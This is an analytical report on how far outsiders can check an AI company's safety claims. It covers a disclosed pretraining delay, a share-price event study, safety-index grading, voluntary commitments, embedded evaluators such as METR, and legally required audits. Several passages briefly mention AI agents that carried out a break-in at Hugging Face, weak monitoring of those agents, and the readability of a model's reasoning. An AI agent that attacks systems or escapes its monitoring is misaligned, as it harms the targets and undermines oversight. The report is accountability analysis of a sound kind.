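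### How Anthropic described its delay to investors and to the public

The prospectus disclosed a delay in pretraining five weeks before Amodei's essay did.

| | Prospectus, 26 October | Essay, 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| Length | "More than a month" | "At least six weeks" |
| Reason | Protecting model weights and intellectual property from theft | Mainly the security of the weights and the quality of alignment |
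| Cost | Pauses could delay revenue and leave Anthropic behind competitors | "Very substantial" in a close race |
| Where it appeared | Among the risks to the business | Among the company's voluntary safety measures |

The October details come from NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* and from Tech Trenches, which summed up the comparison as "Same fact, two audiences." Both audiences learned that the delay was costly, which gave investors a reason to pay less for the shares and the public a reason to believe that Anthropic meant what it said. Amodei wrote that the company was acting "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety".

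The two texts probably describe one delay, but they could describe two decisions if Anthropic first delayed the run to prevent theft and later extended the delay to work on alignment.

American securities law gives the October version more weight. People who buy shares can sue a company over a materially false prospectus without proving that it meant to deceive them. Officials review a prospectus before the shares can be sold but don't vouch for it, and Anthropic states on the cover of its filing that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". Since the listing, investors could also sue for fraud over a false statement in an essay, but they would have to prove that the company knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

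However, shareholders can recover only what a false statement cost them. If Anthropic had invented the delay, they would have lost nothing, because the company would have been further ahead than they thought. They would have paid too much if Anthropic had blamed security for a delay caused by a failed experiment or late chips. The threat of lawsuits is therefore better evidence for Anthropic's stated reason than for the delay itself. This helps to answer the suspicion that Anthropic presented an ordinary gap between training runs as a pause. But the reason in the prospectus was theft, which any company wants to prevent, and outsiders have only the essay as evidence for the claim about alignment.

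The two documents differ more on the use of AI to build better AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the filing that this was the core of Anthropic's business plan, and that the company expected to lose to its rivals if this failed. In November Amodei asked for legal speed limits to keep the process from running fully by itself. These positions are compatible if the law binds every leading company and still lets models do much of the research. Even so, investors read about a race that Anthropic had to win, while Amodei told the public that he wanted to slow it.

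Mowshowitz also thought the filing played down the danger and the company's willingness to make sacrifices for safety. He took it to mean that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators but would not otherwise slow down unless the whole industry did. A month later, Anthropic adopted its 14-day rule without waiting for its rivals.

### Why did the shares rise on 30 November?

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to close at $106.45 on the day Amodei's essay appeared, according to WPXI. Tech Trenches, writing about a rise of around 7% that morning, concluded that "the market did not read six weeks as a cost". The price can't support that conclusion because, as Tech Trenches acknowledged, the essay might not have caused the rise.

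Economists measure how investors respond to news with an event study. They estimate what a share would have earned on an ordinary day, given what the market did, and subtract that from what it actually earned:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here β measures how strongly the share usually moves with the market, and α is its average return when the market is flat. Researchers usually estimate both from 100 or more trading days before the event. They compare the abnormal return with the share's normal daily swings to see whether chance could easily explain the result.

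The Nasdaq Composite index rose 1.45% that day, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). If α is zero, Anthropic's abnormal return was 14.4% with a β of 1 and 13.0% with a β of 2, so the rise in the wider market explains little of the gain.

Trading began on 19 November, so only five daily returns came before the essay, far too few to estimate the share's β or its usual daily swings. The swings were evidently large. The shares opened at $111.50 on the first day and touched $73.85 on 25 November, according to *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026). They gained about 11% on the last trading day before the essay and 8.3% on 3 December. If the standard deviation of daily returns were 2%, an abnormal return of 14.4% would be more than seven standard deviations, clearly more than chance. If it were 8%, the same return would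 be 1.8 standard deviations, and researchers would not normally rule out chance.

Other news affected the price that day. MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, added Anthropic to its Global Standard Indexes as of the close on 30 November, as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes* confirms. Funds that copy those indexes had to buy the shares. Anthropic joined the Nasdaq-100 separately, on 21 December, according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026).

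Index buying may not explain the whole rise either. MSCI had announced the addition after the first day of trading, so investors had time to buy early. SpaceX's shares fell almost 7% when the company joined the Nasdaq-100 in July. finanzen.at's *Why Anthropic Stock Is Up Today* (2026) credited a general rebound in AI shares. CFi.CN's *AI安全框架与MSCI纳入提振Anthropic股价* (2026), a Chinese market note, listed the MSCI addition, bargain hunting and new "buy" ratings from brokers. According to the note, Amodei's safety proposals had also reassured some investors.

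The timing gives the essay only part of the credit at most.

| Time in New York, 30 November | Rise since the previous close |
|---|---|
| 8:53 am, before the market opened | More than 3% |
| 9:30 am, opening price of $96.62 | 5.2% |
| 12:50 pm | 10.5% |
| Close, $106.45 | 15.9% |

EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026) reported the early rise and linked it to the index. Lotz's report on the essay is dated 14 minutes later, though some traders may already have read the essay. Two-thirds of the day's gain came after the market opened, when the delay was already in the news. Prices usually respond quickly to a surprise, so a climb that lasted all day fits the index buying and the general rebound at least as well as it fits a reaction to the delay.

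Most importantly, investors already knew about a delay. Anthropic had disclosed it before the shares began trading, and then sold them at $83, above its original range of $70 to $78. That price should already have reflected what investors thought of a month's delay. The essay added that the delay would last somewhat longer and that other measures would come with it. The strong demand for the shares shows that the disclosure didn't scare buyers away, but they might have paid more without it.

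MarketBeat's automated commentary that day was inconsistent, labeling the delay neutral news in *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Gap Up* and negative news in *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%*.

Even a clean event study would measure only what investors expect to earn. They might welcome Amodei's proposals because they value safety, or because the proposed law would burden competitors. A rise in the share price would also make the delay less convincing as a costly signal, since the founders and many employees own shares. A fall on the news of an unexpected delay would have been better evidence of a sacrifice.

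### What customers say and what they buy

Customers give stronger evidence that they value safety when they sacrifice something for it, by paying more for a safer model or accepting a less capable one. A manager who says in a survey that safety matters gives up nothing, and downloading a free app to support a company takes only a minute. Amodei's remark about what businesses want is weaker evidence than any of these, because it is a seller's account of what buyers prefer.

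Anthropic's sales have grown quickly, but the figures don't show why customers bought. According to The Indian Express, more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, up from about 950 a year earlier. For every $100 that customers had spent a year earlier, the same group was now spending about $900, even counting those who left. But Claude also became much more capable that year, so customers would have bought more of it even if they had ignored safety.

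The break-ins of summer 2026 offer a rough test, because customers who pay by use can cut their spending at once. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter, according to Mowshowitz. Combined with the half-year figure in the prospectus, that implies growth of about 150% in the second quarter. Growth rates usually fall as a company gets bigger, but Anthropic also added less revenue in dollars, roughly $5 billion compared with $7 billion the quarter before.

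Mowshowitz blames the slowdown on the products, saying that users disliked several versions of Opus and that OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He adds that Anthropic struggled that quarter "relative to OpenAI", whose agents had carried out the attack on Hugging Face. Customers who left Anthropic because of its break-ins would have had little reason to choose OpenAI. Quality therefore seems to have mattered more to buyers than the incidents did, although some customers may have left both companies without it showing in the totals.

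A good public reputation might still bring in business indirectly. In the prospectus, Anthropic called individual users a "powerful top-of-funnel engine". The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* explains that this means people who like Claude recommend it at work. Someone who first tried Claude because Anthropic seemed responsible could therefore bring in a whole company. But in the passage the article quotes, Anthropic credits these recommendations to the value users get from Claude and doesn't mention safety.

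Anthropic estimated in its prospectus that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. On revenue of $33.2 billion, that is about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. The company keeps earning money from these customers while it investigates them, so faster enforcement would reduce its revenue. It expects the share to fall as enforcement improves, but the reported share would also fall if the company looked less carefully for violations.

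### Did customers punish Anthropic for refusing the Pentagon?

Anthropic's dispute with the Department of Defense is a better test than the incidents. The company publicly refused to drop its limits on military use of Claude, and the government tried to make the refusal expensive by cutting off federal business and labelling the company a supply-chain risk.

Anthropic warned in the prospectus that the fight could cause "significant reputational harm" however the courts ruled, according to Nolan. Customers might delay purchases, cancel them or demand extra protection in their contracts. A district court largely sided with the company in August, finding that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided appeals panel upheld the supply-chain label, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

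Its business grew quickly anyway. The table's figures come from AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, which gives revenue as an annual rate based on recent sales.

| 2026 | Annual revenue rate | Valuation | Valuation per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | $14 billion | $380 billion | $27 |
| May | $47 billion | $965 billion | $21 |

The May funding round made Anthropic more valuable than OpenAI for the first time, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). Investors paid less for each dollar of revenue in May than in February, so growth in sales more than accounts for the higher valuation. The increase therefore doesn't show that investors rewarded the refusal. The lower price per dollar of revenue doesn't show that they punished it either, because investors commonly pay less per dollar as a company gets larger.

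At least one customer with a lot to lose stayed with Anthropic. The chief executive of Palantir, a major Pentagon contractor, confirmed in March that the company would keep using Claude, according to Edgy Optimist's *AI, at a Crossroads*. Palantir may have approved of Anthropic's stand, or it may have found Claude too useful to replace.

Anthropic could use its sales records to tell these explanations apart. If the supply-chain label hurt it, spending after February should have grown more slowly among customers with federal contracts than among similar customers without them. If the refusal attracted business, new customers without federal contracts should have arrived faster than improvements in its models would explain, and some should have chosen Claude over a rival that was cheaper or performed better in their own tests.

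## How well can outside graders and evaluators check a company's claims?

Only Anthropic has the sales records that could show why its customers stayed. AI companies also hold most of the evidence about safety, including test logs, training schedules and budgets. Some outsiders work around this by grading what companies publish, and others go into the companies to look at the records.

### The AI Safety Index

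The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from new technology, gives AI companies letter grades in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The Summer 2026 edition, the fourth, covers nine companies and uses evidence up to 3 June, before that summer's break-ins.

The institute's staff gathered facts on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. They used company documents, news reports and the results of outside safety tests. They also surveyed all nine companies, and five responded.

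Seven reviewers then graded the companies. They included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, and Sneha Revanur, who founded a youth organisation that campaigns for AI regulation. Reviewers graded only the domains they knew well and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the grades to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, averaged them within each domain, and then averaged the six domain scores.

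| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score | Current harms only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | D- |
| Z.ai (China) | D | D- | 0.88 | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | D- | D- | 0.87 | C- |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek (China) | D | F | 0.47 | D- |
| Mistral (France) | Not graded | F | 0.33 | F |

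Letter grades can make small differences look large. The institute's table rounds down, so OpenAI's 2.28 earns a C because a C+ starts at 2.3, although the accompanying text calls the same score a C+. If all seven reviewers graded a domain and one raised OpenAI's grade by a full letter, its overall score would rise by about 0.024 (1 ÷ 7 ÷ 6), roughly the 0.02 it needed for a C+. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the reviewers disagreed.

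Meta climbed from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Meta, xAI, Z.ai and DeepSeek all had a D in the previous edition, so the gaps between them were probably small. Meta had since published a more detailed safety framework and a safety report on its Muse Spark model. Reviewers also noticed that the company took the risks of advanced AI more seriously after a change of leadership.

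xAI had answered the previous edition's survey but did not answer this one. A reviewer found "gaping holes" in its tests, and the panel saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team. Reviewers also cited reports that Grok had generated sexual images of children on a large scale. Some of xAI's fall may come from a change in the Index, because the institute had added indicators for safety incidents and military use.

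### How facts about outside testing become a grade

One of the six indicators under risk assessment covers outside testing before release. The institute looked into who had tested each company's leading model, how long they had, what access they got, who paid them and whether they could publish.

OpenAI named several private testers and the American and British government institutes for GPT-5.5, and said the longest continuous access had lasted two to three weeks. Meta named eight outside organisations for Muse Spark. Anthropic named only the British institute for Claude Opus 4.7 and did not say how long it had access. xAI named no outside testers in its card for Grok 4.1.

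The reviewers saw these facts alongside those for the other five indicators and gave each company one grade for the whole domain. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each got a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D-. Because no indicator has its own score, readers can't tell how much Anthropic's short list of testers lowered its grade, or whether Meta's longer list helped.

OpenAI also disclosed that outsiders finished testing GPT-5.5 only after its own staff had begun using the model widely. The institute criticised this in its findings and wrote that no other company had disclosed the order. But its own grading sheet records that Meta's outside tests came before wide internal use. Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not specify the order and escaped the criticism, so the companies that said less came off better, as in Lyon and Maxwell's model of greenwashing.

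### The White House commitments

The second set of grades comes from *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which checked whether AI companies had kept eight specific commitments to the American government. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in 2024. They promised, among other things, to attack their own models in tests, protect model weights from theft, reward outsiders who report flaws, and label pictures and sound made by AI.

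The researchers turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied them to all 16 companies, making 480 judgements. They accepted only evidence that the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024. Two researchers scored every case independently and agreed on 363, about 76%. The whole team settled the other 117 by discussion.

OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators, Anthropic 24, Google 23 and Apple four. The average score was 53%, and the six members of the Frontier Model Forum scored highest.

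The companies did worst on protecting model weights. The researchers give the average as both 17% and 23% because they score Palantir inconsistently. Their detailed scoring automatically gives Palantir full marks because it doesn't develop frontier models, which makes the average 23%. But their summary lists Palantir among the companies with zero, which makes the average 17%. The next lowest average, 34%, was for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. The researchers found this surprising, because a company that offers such rewards has every reason to advertise them.

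Automatic marks also affect the ranking at the top. Eight companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated pictures and sound because they made neither. Anthropic got four of its 24 points this way. It met 20 of the 26 indicators that applied to it, or 77%, the same share as Google, which met 23 of 30.

One indicator is whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats, such as an employee who tries to copy the weights. Anthropic got the point because its Responsible Scaling Policy mentioned such a programme. Meta had announced that it intended to start one, which wasn't enough. OpenAI got no point because the researchers found no evidence of a programme.

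OpenAI scored one point higher than Anthropic overall. If OpenAI already had an insider programme, publishing a sentence about it would have increased that lead to two points without making its model weights any safer.

### Better practice or better disclosure?

Both groups of graders acknowledge this difficulty. The Future of Life Institute writes that it can't independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are true. Wang and colleagues point out that only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, so a company could have kept the others without saying so publicly.

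If Alder, the invented company, has a good insider programme but says nothing about it, Alder scores zero. If it then describes the programme on its website, it scores one. If it closes the programme a year later but leaves the page up, it still scores one.

The two studies treated Meta's record on children very differently. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because it worked with child-protection organisations. They noted that encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of abuse, but they had decided to credit constructive steps even when a company also did something that undermined them. A reviewer for the Index, who could draw on news reports, called Meta "notorious" for child-safety problems and cited a jury finding of $375 million.

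The Index's reviewers also used news reports to compare companies' policies with their conduct. Meta's whistleblower policy scored reasonably well, but the company lost credit for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

Grades for current harms, in the last column of the first table, depend more on outside tests and recorded incidents than on what a company writes about itself. Z.ai and Alibaba did better than Meta in that domain, although neither has published a safety framework. This suggests that Meta's documents contributed a good deal to its fourth place overall.

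A ranking based only on companies' documents can differ greatly from reviewers' grades. The *AI Transparency Atlas* ranked xAI among the leaders, but half a year later the Index's reviewers gave it a failing grade.

The Index has its own weakness, because some of its indicators measure whether a company shares its authors' concerns or cooperates with them. One indicator is whether the company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that people can control it. Another is whether it answered the institute's survey. A careful company could disagree with the call or be too busy for the survey. But these are only two of the 37 indicators, and answering detailed questions does help outsiders.

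### Do the two rankings agree?

Only four companies appear in both studies.

| Company | White House commitments, end of 2024 | AI Safety Index, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% (1st of 16) | 2.28 (2nd of 9) |
| Anthropic | 80% (2nd) | 2.66 (1st) |
| Google | 77% (3rd) | 2.01 (3rd) |
| Meta | 67% (joint 5th) | 1.32 (4th) |

The two studies rank these four companies in the same order, except that OpenAI and Anthropic are swapped. This similarity could be chance, since two unrelated rankings of four companies would agree at least this closely one time in six. Of the 24 possible orders, four match a given order exactly or with one neighbouring pair swapped.

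The rankings are also related, since both reward companies that publish a lot. Anthropic may have moved ahead because it improved, because OpenAI got worse, or because the graders asked different questions. Wang and colleagues gave credit for teaching workers to use AI, on which Anthropic scored nothing, and did not consider lobbying or plans for controlling superintelligence. The Index's evidence is also 17 months newer, and its reviewers heavily criticised the companies' retreat from promises to pause.

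The studies differ most in how favorably they rate the industry. Meta kept two-thirds of its promises according to one study and received a D+ in the other. A company can keep most of a set of modest promises and still lack a credible plan for controlling very powerful AI. No company scored above a D+ in the Index's existential safety domain.

### What could METR check inside Anthropic?

An embedded evaluator, who works inside a company with access close to an employee's, can compare the company's documents with its records. METR had been moving towards this kind of work for some time, and its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) set out a plan to assess each company's overall risk of losing control of AI, partly from information the companies would supply. Assessing whole companies covers models that staff use internally for months before launch, or that never launch.

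The Index recorded no independent review of safety evaluations at any of the nine companies, apparently because its search covered the documents on each company's leading model. But METR's *Featured Research* lists a March 2026 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage and an 8 May review of the company's February risk report.

METR's May review, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), dealt with the risks of AI that automates AI research. The reviewers objected that Anthropic's argument missed the important possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of it. They also cited earlier METR research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from the kind of survey they were reviewing.

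METR wrote one version of this review for the report as it stood on 27 April and another that allowed for changes it expected Anthropic to make. An appendix explains the main differences. Otherwise, readers would see only a corrected report and not know what had been wrong with it.

METR's review covered only Opus 4.6 and less capable models. By the time METR published it, Anthropic was already using Mythos Preview internally, so the review did not cover the model of greatest concern. Any evaluator who works from a finished report will have this problem when new models arrive every few weeks.

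From August to October, METR's researchers worked inside Anthropic and studied the speed-up directly. Their central estimate was that the pace of progress had doubled within a year, but Tech Trenches gives their range as 1.3 to 3 times. At those rates, Anthropic would need between four and a little over nine months to make what used to be a year's progress.

METR's estimate therefore still spanned a wide range after eleven weeks inside the company. It also covers only well-specified tasks, and performance on vaguer work, such as choosing a research question, may have improved at a different rate. An outside estimate is still worth much more than Anthropic's own, because Anthropic has reasons to make its progress look fast to investors and manageable to regulators.

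The estimate leaves most of Anthropic's safety claims unchecked. It doesn't show whether the company's safeguards work, whether its staff had enough time to test Fable 5.2, or why Anthropic delayed pretraining.

Anthropic also limited what its staff could tell METR, and they could not discuss model architectures. A company has good commercial reasons for such a rule, but architecture can matter for safety, as the leaked report about Astra's reasoning suggested. An evaluator could measure how readable a model's reasoning was, but staff could not explain a change in readability that came from the model's design.

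### What has OpenAI offered?

OpenAI has matched Anthropic's promise to admit embedded evaluators and has run a trial with METR's researchers. Earlier, when METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in, its team read the agents' logs, so it did not have to rely on OpenAI's summary.

The investigation showed how a company's models had behaved in a particular failure, which Anthropic's arrangement with METR did not. But METR began it after the damage was done. An evaluator already working inside a company might notice weak monitoring before an incident, as some of OpenAI's employees did that year.

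An evaluator also needs the company's staff to be willing to talk. OpenAI dismissed Korbak, who had been its main contact for METR. Even if the dismissal was justified, his former colleagues have reason to be more careful about what they tell the next evaluator.

The terms for ordinary outside testers are better documented because the Future of Life Institute collected them. The table compares these terms with the audits that Illinois will require.

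| | OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Illinois audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | Offered to all testers, and some decline | Google pays testers for their time | Not specified | The company may pay, but not according to the result |
| Access | A version trained without refusals, for up to three weeks | Safety filters off, for up to three weeks | Pre-release versions, length not specified | Everything reasonably necessary, unredacted |
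| Publication | Pre-release findings need approval | Google publishes its own summary | Testers may publish after the company's review | The company must publish a summary and a redacted report |

OpenAI's rules on publishing outside test results depend on when the testing happens. Anyone who tests a model after its release may publish without asking. Results from before the release are confidential until OpenAI approves them, and OpenAI has the final say on what its system card contains. Outside testers therefore have the least freedom to disclose a serious fault before launch, when the finding could still stop the release.

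### Audits required by law

From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require large developers of frontier models to hire an outside auditor every year. A company that becomes large enough after that date will have 90 days to comply. The auditor must follow accepted standards and have access to people who understand the safety of frontier models. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other.

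The auditor will see unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the law. The auditor must report whether the company substantially complied with the law's requirements on safety frameworks and describe how they reached that view, and the lead auditor must sign the report. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

These audits could catch the kind of decoupling Meyer and Rowan described. If Alder promised to hold back any model that failed its weapons test and then released one, an auditor with the test results would find out, but readers of Alder's website could not.

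The audit will be much less useful if the policy is weak. If Alder had promised only to "review the release" of a model that failed, the auditor would check that somebody held a review, and Alder would pass while selling the failed model. Thresholds without numbers, which the Index's reviewers also criticised, will make the auditor's job even harder.

State officials will receive the redacted report, so neither they nor the public will see what the company deletes. A federal law like Anthropic's October draft could also override the requirement before the first audit.

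In Europe, companies can sign a code of practice on how to meet their duties under the AI Act. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for the most serious risks, and to give them adequate time, information and access. They are excused from this if the model is demonstrably as safe as an earlier one or if they can't find a suitable evaluator after reasonable efforts. The second exception may be hard to police, because few organisations can do this work and the company decides how hard to look.

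### Who pays, who chooses the questions and who may publish?

Most arrangements forbid a company to pay for a favourable result, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind both say they never pay for one. But payment can influence an evaluator in other ways. Suppose three firms are qualified to audit Alder, and Alder hires a different one after every critical report. Even though Alder has never tied a fee to a result, all three firms will notice that critical reports lose them work. Illinois could prevent this by having a public body assign the auditors and charge the companies for them.

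An evaluator that refuses fees can still depend on the companies it evaluates. OpenAI lists METR among the evaluators with which it has no financial ties, but it gives free use of its models to outside assessors who need it. METR says that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided it with access to their models and tokens to run them. An organisation that studies frontier models needs access to them, so a company that has never paid it a fee could still punish it by withdrawing that access.

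The graders and evaluators differ more in their freedom to choose questions than in their funding. The Index can ask about military contracts or lobbying whether or not the companies like it, but it has to rely on published answers. METR could examine Anthropic's work from the inside, but only with Anthropic's agreement. An evaluator would be in a stronger position if the company agreed in advance to answer any question about its published safety claims.

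A company needs to be able to remove trade secrets and working attacks from an evaluator's report, but it doesn't need power over the evaluator's conclusions. OpenAI's right to approve METR's text on GPT-5 gave the company more control than it needed to protect such details. A fairer agreement would set a deadline for the company's review and let the evaluator state how many passages the company removed and whether any of them affected the findings.
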